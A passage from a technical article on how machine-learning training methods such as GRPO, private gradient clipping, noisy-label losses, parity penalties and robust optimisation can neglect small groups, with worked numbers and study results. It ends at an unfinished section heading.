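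Dai and colleagues argue that GRPO favours the majority in clinical data for two reasons besides its larger number of cases. First, GRPO divides by the spread of rewards across the sampled answers to a prompt, which gives extra weight to prompts with little variation, and they say these tend to be easy majority cases. Second, a prompt contributes nothing to training when every sampled answer fails, which excludes the hard minority cases on which the model always fails.

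The formulas support only part of this. Dividing by the spread raises the relative weight of prompts at 5% and 95% success by the same amount, and cases that the model always gets right give no training signal, just like those it always gets wrong. GRPO gives more weight to cases on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, whichever group they come from. If the model's success rate is 80% in group A and 5% in group B, an average prompt from B has little more than a third of the multiplier of one from A. If the rates later reach 95% and 20%, B's prompts have nearly three times the multiplier of A's.

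A missing training signal matters more when the model always fails a prompt than when it always answers correctly, even if both are equally common. A model that always answers correctly has little left to learn from the prompt, whereas one that always fails gets no help from the reward. It can still improve on that prompt through what it learns from others, but this helps least for a group whose cases need different reasoning.

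GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can help hard cases. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts with eight answers each, the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts reached 99% with GRPO and 88% without the division. However, each prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt could not worsen results on another, as it can when patients' cases share a model.

Dai and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) allows a rough test on real groups of patients. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the spread. Neither method learns from silent prompts. For the medical model QoQ-Med3-8B, the largest gap in true positive rates between groups was 10.4 points with GRPO and 6.9 with RLOO. For another, MedGemma-4B, it was 6.5 with GRPO and 10.4 with RLOO. If dividing by the spread systematically favoured majority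 patients, GRPO should have had the larger gap for both models.

Dai and colleagues also report that gaps between patient groups widened during training with the baseline methods, and that their own method, EQPO, narrowed them by giving more weight to small or low-scoring groups. This fits the idea that GRPO neglects minorities. But their main results compare scores by group and don't count silent prompts, where the samples are all wrong or all right, so the smaller number of minority cases could explain the widening by itself. Counting silent prompts in each group would help distinguish between these explanations.

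Results by task and by language come closer to such a measurement. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites a finding that the share of prompts without a gradient varies drastically between tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), accuracy on the worst-performing task rose and then declined under the baseline methods, but a method that shifted weight towards weak or slowly improving tasks avoided the decline. In *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), training in one language often improved performance in many others, but sometimes caused severe losses in other languages on abilities outside the training task. However, these tasks are not groups of people, and a loss in one language can have causes other than missing gradients.

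Hard prompts have another disadvantage if trainers look only at prompts with mixed results. If a prompt's true success rate is 5%, a set of ten answers with mixed results is 12.5% correct on average, so the prompt looks easier than it is. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, among such sets, correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They acknowledge that the bias in the average reward disappears when sets that are all correct or all wrong are included.

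### Remedies that can make the neglect worse

The direct way to avoid getting only wrong answers to a prompt is to draw more answers. At a 5% success rate, the chance that every answer is wrong falls from 60% with ten answers to about 4% with 64. But this takes a lot of computation, and hard prompts need the most answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 answers for its average update to come within 5% of its limit, while a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11.

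Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward, because they give no gradient, and draws others until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but the model must still generate the answers that are discarded. In Koyluoglu's tests, DAPO generated 2.1 times as many answers as his own method to reach the same accuracy. DAPO also doesn't help with prompts the model can never answer correctly, since it usually replaces them with different prompts.

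Some methods go further and avoid selecting prompts that the model has already failed. Koyluoglu describes one called MobileRL, which trains agents to operate phones. If the model fails a task throughout two passes through the data, MobileRL lowers the task's chance of selection, then removes it after a further cooldown of three passes. Critics fear this kind of rule because repeated failure reduces a sample's weight to zero. The rule would remove a small group's cases most often if the model fails those cases most often at the start.

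Removing samples the model gets wrong also assumes that it will keep getting them wrong. In a study of search agents that Koyluoglu cites, about 20% of the queries went from giving no training signal to giving one during training. His own method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight initial answers were correct, and favours the bins that currently produce varied results. It rarely draws from unproductive bins but never removes them, so hard prompts can still be used. A small group whose prompts are mostly in the all-wrong bin would still get few chances early on. Koyluoglu measured accuracy on maths, code and research tasks, and did not measure it separately for groups of people.

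### Clipping gradients to protect privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a trained model. The usual training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), computes a separate gradient for each sample and measures its length, or norm. It then multiplies the gradient by

the smaller of 1 and (limit / norm)

and adds random noise to the total. With a limit of 1, a gradient of norm 0.5 keeps its full length, while a gradient of norm 4 shrinks to a quarter of its length.

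Clipping usually shrinks the gradients of badly predicted samples most, since those gradients tend to be larger. In the example, the ratio between the two gradients falls from eight to two. Badly predicted samples still count for at least as much as well-predicted ones, but clipping does harm by reducing the extra influence that lets ordinary training correct errors.

That loss can change which group a training step favours. Suppose a step uses 850 people from A with gradients of norm 0.5 and 150 from B with gradients of norm 4, and all of A's gradients point in the opposite direction to B's. Without clipping, A's gradients add up to 425 and B's to 600, so the update favours B. Clipping each gradient to a maximum norm of 1 cuts B's total to 150 and leaves A's unchanged, so the update favours A. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) proposes such changes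 in direction as the cause of unequal harm from private training.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reports that DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned than for lighter-skinned faces when models classified gender and age. It also reduced accuracy disproportionately for tweets in African-American English when models classified sentiment. Both clipping and noise can contribute. The noise is the same size whichever group supplied the gradients, so it obscures a small group's signal more easily.

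*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) likewise found that underrepresented and complex groups were harmed most. The paper acknowledges that clipping can protect a model from outliers, but argues that members of a minority are not outliers. Its method adjusts each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts it. More recent methods change the clipping limit during training. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for that limit, to preserve the gradients of minorities and of groups that the model easily confuses with others.

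But a lower limit does not always widen the gap. It cuts gradients more severely, but it also reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. In *Privacy at a Price*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested limits of 1, 2 and 10 on the Adult income data, on bank customers and on images of handwritten digits. With a limit of 1, the accuracy gap began to widen only at much stronger privacy settings than with a limit of 10.

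They also found that the gap grew as they added noise, then shrank as they added more. With enough noise, the model's predictions resembled random guesses for everyone, so the narrow gap was a case of levelling down.

### Treating errors as bad labels

Some training methods deliberately give less weight to samples the model fits poorly. Under cross-entropy, a mislabelled sample can have one of the largest gradients in the data, and a flexible network may memorise the error. A developer who suspects many labelling errors therefore has good reason to reduce the weight of samples whose labels the model predicts with low probability.

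Generalised cross-entropy does this through the loss itself. If p is now the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, then

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

size of the gradient = p^q × (1 − p)

The parameter q is between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0. With q = 0.7, the gradient for a sample at p = 0.01 is about an eighth as large as for one at p = 0.5, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy it would be twice as large. With q = 1, the gradient is p(1 − p), the same factor as in the parity penalty, and the ratio is again about 1/25. In this family of losses, errors do lower a sample's weight.

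Bootstrapping, another such method, replaces the recorded label with a blend of that label and the model's prediction. Suppose the blend is 80% recorded label and 20% predicted label. If the model confidently classifies a correctly labelled positive person as negative, that person's target becomes 0.8 instead of 1. This moves the target towards the model's prediction, which slightly weakens the correction.

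Filters remove suspicious samples altogether, for example those with the highest loss. They can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label that follows a minority's pattern. In the earlier cut-off example, B is 5% of the people, and 40% of B score between 3 and 5, where members of B are positive and members of A are negative. Suppose a model sees only the score and predicts the true frequency of positives at each score. It gives people in that range a 17% chance of being positive, so the members of B there, who are 2% of all people, have the highest loss in the data. A filter that drops the 2% of samples with the highest loss removes exactly these people, although their labels are correct and they are the only evidence that B needs a different cut-off.

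Confident learning is a more careful way to find label errors. A developer trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and flags labels that differ from the model's high-confidence predictions. Parikh and colleagues adapted the method to image segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel as inside or outside an object. In photographs of skin lesions, before they altered any labels, the rate of suspected errors was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. They think these figures mostly reflect existing differences in image difficulty or in how people drew the outlines. They used the flags to audit the data, but a developer who deleted every flagged pixel would remove about twice as large a share of the labels for darker-skinned patients as for lighter-skinned patients.

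They also tested several training methods after altering one group's labels. On photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for half of the women and left the men's unchanged. On the skin images, they gave half of the darker-skinned cases looser outlines drawn by other annotators. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, where 100% is perfect, and the gap between the two groups. Removing boundary labels means ignoring the edges of the affected group's outlines, where errors are most likely.

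| Training method | Faces: overlap | Faces: gap | Skin lesions: overlap | Skin lesions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 93.1% | 5.5 points | 81.7% | 19.6 points |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 92.3% | 6.6 points | 80.0% | 14.6 points |
| Bootstrapping | 92.8% | 5.8 points | 80.2% | 14.7 points |
| Removing boundary labels | 91.5% | 7.9 points | 79.7% | 14.6 points |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0% | 5.6 points | 79.6% | 13.6 points |
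| Equalised odds penalty | 93.0% | 5.7 points | 79.8% | 13.9 points |

On face images, no method narrowed the gap, and removing the women's boundary labels widened it most. Many of the labels were wrong, which should have favoured methods that give less weight to suspect labels. But the errors were systematic. When half of a group's labels are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error as a pattern, so a loss that gives less weight to isolated samples the model gets wrong helps little.

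On skin lesions, every method narrowed the gap and lowered average overlap. If the average weights each group by its number of images, predictions must have become worse for lighter skin. If lighter-skinned images also made up more than about two-fifths of the total, predictions improved for darker skin. The parity penalties had much the same effect as the methods that discount errors, so discounting probably doesn't explain the result.

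Parikh and colleagues did better by keeping the affected group's labels and giving the model each image's group as an input. At prediction time, they set that input so that the model drew every outline in the style of the group with cleaner labels. On faces, this raised average overlap to 96.8% and cut the gap to 0.5 points. The method requires someone to identify which group has cleaner labels. An automatic version chooses the group with the lowest loss early in training, but a low loss may only mean that the group's images are easier. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend that an expert check the choice.

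## When parity fails for new cases or for smaller subgroups

Equalised odds stops a model from having higher error rates for a minority, but only among the people used to check it. A model that satisfies it on the training data can still violate it on new cases, and a model that satisfies it for women as a whole can still violate it for older women. If a group is small, the check may provide very little evidence about whether the model satisfies equalised odds for that group.

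### From training data to new cases

Once a large network fits its training data, an equalised odds penalty has almost nothing left to correct, even if the network still makes errors on new cases.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise five conditions using a set of about 223,000 chest X-rays, holding out a fifth of them. They also had a test set of 234 images that radiologists had labelled. The table shows the gap in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions. The equal-loss penalty grows with the difference between the average losses for men and women.

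| Training | Gap on training images | Gap on held-out images | Gap on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The gap on the training images was close to zero with or without a penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the test images that a penalty can make a network less fair than average-loss training does. But the test set has only 234 images. If 15 of its roughly 105 women had a condition, an AUC of 0.80 for women would have a standard error of about 0.07. The average also ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences raise it instead of cancelling out.

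The nearly 45,000 held-out images are better evidence. On these, the equalised odds penalty left the gap unchanged at 0.007 and made predictions slightly worse for both sexes, lowering AUC from 0.753 to 0.739 for men and 0.742 for women. The equal-loss penalty raised AUC to about 0.77 for both. It also lowered AUC on the training images from 0.95 to 0.91, so it may have helped by making the network memorise less.

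The same researchers found a clearer failure in face recognition, where they trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training set, it widened from 4.2 points to 8.1, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

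In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) showed that a fairness penalty can stop having an effect once a network fits its training data. They tested MinDiff, a penalty from the TensorFlow machine-learning library that aims at equal opportunity by comparing the scores of people in different groups whose true label is positive. The networks had to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where only 6% of the blond people are men. In a small network that couldn't fit all the training photographs, the strongest penalty narrowed the gap in true positive rates on test photographs from 49 percentage points to 37. In the largest network, the gap went from 42.5 points to 41.6, which is within the variation between runs. Large networks reached zero training loss less than halfway through training, and the gap on the training photographs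 disappeared at the same point.

Veldanda and colleagues then kept the large network from fitting its training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a set level. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the cut-offs for men and women until the gap was at most 10 points, then measured overall error. The large network's error was 6.1% with MinDiff alone and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either remedy. With early stopping, tripling the penalty's strength cut the error from 5.45% to 4.70%, which suggests the penalty was having an effect again. Flooding helped much less on a second dataset, photographs of birds.

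They point out that a demographic parity penalty doesn't switch off in this way, since even a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity.

### When few group labels are available

A network can also overfit the penalty without predicting every label correctly. Developers often know the sensitive attribute of only a few people, and they can compute a parity penalty only for those people. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case by training a small network on the whole Adult training set but applying MinDiff to just 0.1% of it, fewer than 50 people. The gap in false positive rates soon vanished among those people, but it kept growing on test data as training continued.

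Even when the researchers stopped training at the best point, MinDiff did no better than the crude method of taking an ordinary model and replacing a random share of its predictions with the favourable outcome. Their own method, FRAPPÉ, did much better, reaching a similarly small gap with fewer errors. It trains an ordinary model first and leaves it unchanged, then uses the penalty to train a small correction to the model's scores, while keeping the corrected scores close to the originals. When group labels were available for everyone, MinDiff and FRAPPÉ performed about equally well.

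Demographic parity can also fail to carry over to new cases. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the parity gap on training and test data for models trained on Compas, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The gap was larger on test data under average-loss training and under all three parity methods tested, especially when there was little training data. With some of the parity methods, the increase was twice as large as with average-loss training.

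They also prove a limit on how much the demographic parity gap can grow on average. For a given amount of data, the limit rises with how much the model depends on its particular training samples and, roughly in proportion, with

1 / (people in A + 2) + 1 / (people in B + 2)

For 1,000 people split evenly between A and B, this sum is about 0.004. If 950 are in A and 50 in B, it is about 0.020, so the limit is five times as high. The limit is an upper bound, so the actual value may be lower, but it shows why parity on the training data guarantees less when one group is small.

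### Subgroups within a group

A group's true positive rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by how many truly positive people each contains. Suppose the model finds 80% of the truly positive people in group A and 40 of the 50 in group B, so equal opportunity holds. B has two subgroups: B1, with 40 truly positive people, and B2, with 10. If the model finds 36 in B1 and 4 in B2, their true positive rates are 90% and 40%. B's rate would still be 80% if the model found all 40 in B1 and none of the 10 in B2.

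In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a classifier that looks fair on a few chosen groups but is very unfair to subgroups formed by combining attributes. For example, suppose there are 400 applicants, 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and half of each subgroup is qualified. A classifier that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else, selects 50% of each race and 50% of each sex. It also satisfies equalised odds for both attributes, because all the true and false positive rates are 50%. Yet it rejects every qualified Black woman and every qualified white man.

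Checking every subgroup separately is impractical, since 20 yes-or-no attributes give over a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. Suppose the classifier selects half of all people. If a subgroup's selection rate is well above or below half, knowing who belongs to it helps predict who gets selected. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the classifier's decisions, using only rules that define subgroups. A rule that beats chance by enough identifies a subgroup whose selection rate differs from the overall rate. To compare false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people whose true label is negative. This search is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard learning methods often work.

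Training can include the same search. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a procedure in which a "learner" improves the classifier while an "auditor" repeatedly finds the subgroup with the worst violation. The procedure converges on the best mixture of classifiers that is fair to subgroups. The survey also cites a 2019 follow-up in which common fairness methods often satisfied parity for single attributes but left large gaps between subgroups that combine attributes.

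Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population. A 40-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap for 40%. The weighting stops an auditor from pursuing chance differences in tiny subgroups, but it also allows serious neglect of the smallest ones.

Closing a gap for one attribute can hurt subgroups defined by another. Cherepanova and colleagues tested the face recognition network with the wider margin for women on a separate set of photographs labelled by race. Accuracy fell in all four racial groups. The largest drop, from 90.2% to 85.6%, was for Asian people, who already had the lowest accuracy.

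Overall scores also show little about who benefits. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied several fairness methods to five datasets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and parity. Of the people whose prediction changed under at least one method, under 9% had it changed by every method. Chance in training also affected whose predictions changed. On Compas, an adversarial method changed 16.5% of predictions in an average run, but only 1.5% of people had theirs changed in all ten runs. Krco and colleagues therefore recommend comparing gaps within subgroups before choosing between models with equal scores.

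### ROAD, parity in unknown subgroups

To compare subgroups, someone must first decide which ones matter. In *On the Fairness Road*, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) aim for parity in subgroups that developers haven't specified. They first trained one model for demographic parity between men and women on the Adult dataset, and another for parity between races on Compas. Within age bands, the gaps between these groups were usually smaller than without parity training, but some remained high, especially in bands with few people.

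Their method is called Robust Optimization for Adversarial Debiasing (ROAD). Like other adversarial methods, it trains the model so that a second network can't guess the sensitive attribute from its predictions. ROAD adds a third network, which gives more weight to people whose attribute is easy to guess. In a simpler version without the third network, the weights follow a formula:

weight = e^(−loss / τ) / average of e^(−loss / τ) over the person's group

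Here "loss" is the guessing network's loss for that person, and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose a group has two members, one whose attribute is easy to guess (a loss of 0.2) and one whose attribute the network can only guess at random (about 0.7). With τ = 0.5 their weights are 1.46 and 0.54, and with τ = 5 they are 1.05 and 0.95. Weights average 1 within each group, so the method can't meet its aim by shifting weight from one group to the other. The third network makes the weights vary smoothly, so similar people get similar weights.

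Grari and colleagues tested ROAD on Compas, on German credit applicants and on law students. They compared only models with an overall gap in selection rates of at most 5 percentage points, and measured the largest gap in any subgroup. For the same worst gap, ROAD was usually more accurate than five other methods. They also redrew the law students' subgroups in different ways without retraining, and ROAD's worst gap was almost always smaller than that of a model trained only for overall parity. But both models were only 60% accurate, compared with 72% for a model trained without fairness constraints.

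ROAD also achieved a better combination of accuracy and equalised odds than the other methods when trained on the 1994 Adult dataset and tested on census data from 2014 and 2015.

These results do not show that ROAD helps the smallest subgroups, because Grari and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 50 people, considering their gaps too volatile to measure. ROAD is also not designed to predict each subgroup well. Its weights apply to the parity term, not the prediction loss, so a model could satisfy that term by selecting people from a subgroup carelessly, as long as it selected them at the right rate. With τ = 0, the model learned to give everyone the same prediction, which closed every gap.

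### How little a small sample shows

Suppose a model finds a share p of the n truly positive people in a test sample. The standard error of that rate, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a group's true positive rate is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is about 13 percentage points with 10 truly positive people and 1.3 points with 1,000. Only truly positive people count towards the sample size, so reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 64 of them, or 640 people in total if the base rate is 10%.

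With 10 truly positive people, a subgroup whose real rate is 60% has a 17% chance of scoring 80% or more in the test. A small subgroup can also score well below its real rate. If an auditor tests 20 separate subgroups of this size, all with a real rate of 80%, there is a 92% chance that at least one scores 60% or less. A result as low as B2's 4 out of 10 has only a 0.6% chance of occurring in any one of these subgroups, but it would occur at least once in about 12% of such audits.

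One remedy is to pull estimates from small samples towards the overall average. Popoola and Sheppard do this when they measure how stable a model's explanations are in different subgroups. They give a subgroup's own result a weight of n / (n + λ), where λ is a number they choose. If we apply this to B2 with λ = 20, its 40% gets a weight of one-third and the 80% average gets two-thirds, for an estimate of 67%. This reduces the noise, but it also pulls the smallest subgroups most strongly towards the average, including any that the model neglects.

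### New York City's audit rule

New York City has written a threshold for small categories into law. Employers there can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023) gives 5 July 2023 as the date enforcement would begin. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that selects candidates must calculate the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". This tests demographic parity but doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool chose the right candidates.

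An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still include the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. Readers can then work out the missing ratio.

The rule's example shows why an auditor might want to exclude a category. Of its 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selects 7 of them, or 41%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79, the lowest of the 14 combined categories. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90, the fourth highest.

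A percentage is a poor threshold for reliability, though, because the standard error depends on the number of people. In another of the rule's examples, 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include them. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a category of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would be accurate to within about one percentage point. In the first example, the auditor must also report that 250 people are of unknown sex or race but leaves them out of every calculation, although they outnumber the three smallest combined categories by more than three to one.

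### Whether per-group performance avoids these problems

A defender of parity can reply that these are failures of measurement and generalisation, which affect per-group performance just as much. For new cases, this is largely right. A network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the worst-group loss on that data is as uninformative as the equalised odds gap. The wider margin for women's faces was meant to improve one group's performance directly, but it made predictions worse for women outside the training data. On the chest X-rays, Cherepanova and colleagues also tried training on whichever sex had the higher loss, and the gaps on held-out and test images hardly changed.

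The reply also partly holds for hidden subgroups. B's accuracy, like its true positive rate, is an average over B1 and B2, so a developer who raises it may be helping only B1. But raising B's accuracy requires better predictions for somebody in B, whereas a developer can close the gap between A and B by making A's predictions worse.

In small samples, some rates can be measured more precisely than others. If group B has 100 people, of whom 10 are truly positive, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points because it is calculated from all 100 people, while a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 13 points because it is calculated from only the 10 positives. Per-group accuracy is therefore easier to measure here than equalised odds, but so is the selection rate, which also uses everyone and doesn't need labels. Accuracy is more precise mostly because it includes the 90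 truly negative people, so it could look good even if the model missed all 10 positives.

Under either approach, a developer can require the whole range of plausible values to pass, not just the estimate, so that a lack of evidence does not count as a pass. When a model correctly identifies 8 of 10 truly positive people in a group, a standard 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from 49% to 94%. That result would fail a required minimum of 70%, and it would not show that the group's rate is within 10 points of another group's 80%.

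## How a group served badly can shrink in later training data

People whom a product serves badly may stop using it, and so stop supplying data for later training runs. Errors can therefore lower a whole group's weight from one run to the next whatever the training rule, although within a single run they lower a sample's weight only under particular rules. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this loop, and one of its examples is speech recognisers that make more errors on minority accents.

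Their model runs in rounds. Each round, some users leave, new users arrive at a fixed rate, and the developer retrains on whoever is now using the product. For each group g:

users next round = users now × ν(L(g)) + newcomers

L(g) is the group's average loss. The retention function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as loss rises. In the simplest version, each error counts as a loss of 1 and ν(L) = 1 − L, so a group with 95% accuracy keeps 95% of its users.

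Suppose 90 people from group A and 10 from group B arrive each round, and retention is 95% in A and 80% in B. A group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, so its long-run size is

newcomers / (1 − retention)

A levels off at 90 / 0.05 = 1,800 users and B at 10 / 0.20 = 50. B then makes up 2.7% of the data, although it is 10% of the newcomers. If each group starts with one round of newcomers, B's share falls to 5.6% after ten rounds and 2.9% after 50. It doesn't fall to zero, because ten more people from B arrive every round.

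Average accuracy can rise as the group shrinks. In the simplest version, where accuracy equals retention, it is 93.5% among newcomers but 94.6% among long-run users, although no prediction has improved. Retraining can widen the difference. Suppose that as B shrinks, A's accuracy rises to 96% and B's falls to 70%. A then grows to 2,250 users, B shrinks to 33, and overall accuracy reaches 95.6%. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that the worse-served group counts for less in the average as it shrinks.

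The loop increases the better-served group's share of the data, even if that group is smaller. In the earlier cut-off example, if B were a quarter of the newcomers, training would produce B's rule. That rule is right about everyone in B but only 90% of A, so A's share would fall.

### When an equal start is unstable

Two groups can start with the same size and loss and still diverge. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the model guesses a single number. The right answer is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, and the loss is the squared error. When the groups are equal in size, the best guess is 0 and everyone's loss is 1.

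Suppose retention is e^(−loss), or 37% at the start, and each group has about 1,000 users. By chance, A has 1,010 and B has 990. Retraining moves the guess to 0.01, so A's loss falls to 0.98 and B's rises to 1.02. After the next departures and arrivals, A has 1,011 users and B has 989. The gap has grown by about 10% and keeps growing until the guess is close to 1.

For groups with equal sizes and equal losses, the condition for instability amounts to

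retention + (fall in retention per unit of loss) × s / (number of groups) > 1

Here s measures how strongly a change in the mix of groups affects their losses. In a model with one parameter, it is the sum of the squared gradients of the groups' losses, divided by the curvature of the average loss. The gradients in the example are −2 and 2 and the curvature is 2, so s = (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. The left side is 0.37 + 0.37 × 4 / 2 = 1.10, which matches the 10% growth.

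If one model is best for both groups, the gradients are zero and so is s. The left side then equals the retention rate, which is below 1, so chance differences in group size shrink over time. High turnover can also keep the groups balanced. If retention were e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay each round. Most users would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from the two groups, so the left side would be 0.68. But with absolute error instead of squared error, no retention function prevents the drift, because the best guess becomes the larger group's answer as soon as one group is larger.

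### Robust training without group labels

Many services don't know which groups their users belong to, so Hashimoto and colleagues propose a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that needs no group labels. It considers every way of reweighting the training samples in which the weights average 1 and the average of (weight − 1)² is at most r. Training then minimises the highest average loss that any of these reweightings can produce. The same quantity can be written as

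robust loss = the minimum over η of C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η

where C is a constant that grows with r. Samples with a loss below η have no effect on training. Above η, a sample's weight is proportional to loss − η. In one of their simulations η is 0.95, so training ignores every sample whose correct label has a predicted probability of at least 39%. A sample at 10% gets about five times the weight of one at 30%.

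If r = (1/α − 1)², the robust loss is at least as high as the loss of any group that makes up a share α or more of the data, because one permitted reweighting gives that group's members a weight of 1/α and everyone else zero. Lowering the robust loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every such group, including groups nobody has identified.

The formula for r produces a larger value than necessary. For a group that is 10% of the data, it gives r = 81, but r = 9 is enough to assign a weight of 10 to a tenth of the samples and zero to the rest. With r = 81, all the weight can go to as little as 1.2% of the samples.

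A second result covers later rounds. Suppose the newcomers are again 90 from A and 10 from B, and no group's retention exceeds 95%. If B's share starts above 5%, it stays above 5% as long as the robust loss stays low enough that 90% of people with that loss would remain. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

They tested the method on a simulated classification task with two groups of 1,000 newcomers per round. One straight line could classify both groups well, but the best line for either group alone classified only half of the other correctly. With average-loss training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With robust training, it stayed at about 80%. Even when a group made up only 1% of the data, robust training kept its accuracy at 75%.

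Their second test used an autocomplete system for tweets. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 366,361 tweets with varying shares of African-American English. They then paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each with the system's help. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the suggestions. The researchers fed these answers into the retention model.

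Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. In the long run, this increase in retention would double the group's size. Satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for Standard American English.

The retention figures are weaker evidence than a field trial would give, because they come from what workers said they would do. The researchers also assigned workers to a dialect at random, so a worker retyping African-American English didn't necessarily speak it. With 50 workers for each combination of model and dialect, a retention rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

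### When the highest losses are mistakes

The main objection to DRO is that samples with high losses may be outliers or mislabelled, in which case DRO focuses training on the samples that deserve the least attention. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a method can protect unknown groups while resisting outliers.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how serious the problem is. On Compas, DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-served group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 samples that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became stable and accurate. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, average-loss training got only slightly worse, but DRO again became inaccurate and unstable.

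Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), drops a small fraction of the highest-loss samples from each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy overall and in the worst-served group, with the same kind of DRO that Hashimoto and colleagues used. The task on CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair.

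| Dataset | Average loss: overall, worst | DRO: overall, worst | DORO: overall, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 69.3%, 68.8% | 67.9%, 67.3% | 69.6%, 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0%, 53.9% | 83.9%, 67.8% | 82.2%, 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0%, 64.6% | 90.1%, 65.6% | 90.1%, 67.2% |

DORO did better than DRO for the worst-served group on all three datasets, though the difference on CelebA is within the margin of error. Most of the gain on CelebA came from DRO itself, which lowered overall accuracy by 11 points.

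Choosing how much data to drop is difficult. On CelebA, dropping 0.5% of the samples worked best, but the smallest group is only about 0.8% of the data. If the model fits that group badly, dropping slightly more could remove most of it. Zhai and colleagues also chose their settings and final models using validation data with group labels, which a service that needs this method wouldn't have. They tried choosing without labels but found no satisfactory way.

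*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) describes another approach, which gives more weight to regions of the data where a second model can predict errors. A badly served group may form such a region, but scattered outliers don't. The method improved AUC for the worst-off groups on three datasets, but it too did worse when labels were noisy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives algorithms with proven limits on the error that outliers can cause.

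Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses in those settings may not belong to the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

### Parity criteria inside the loop

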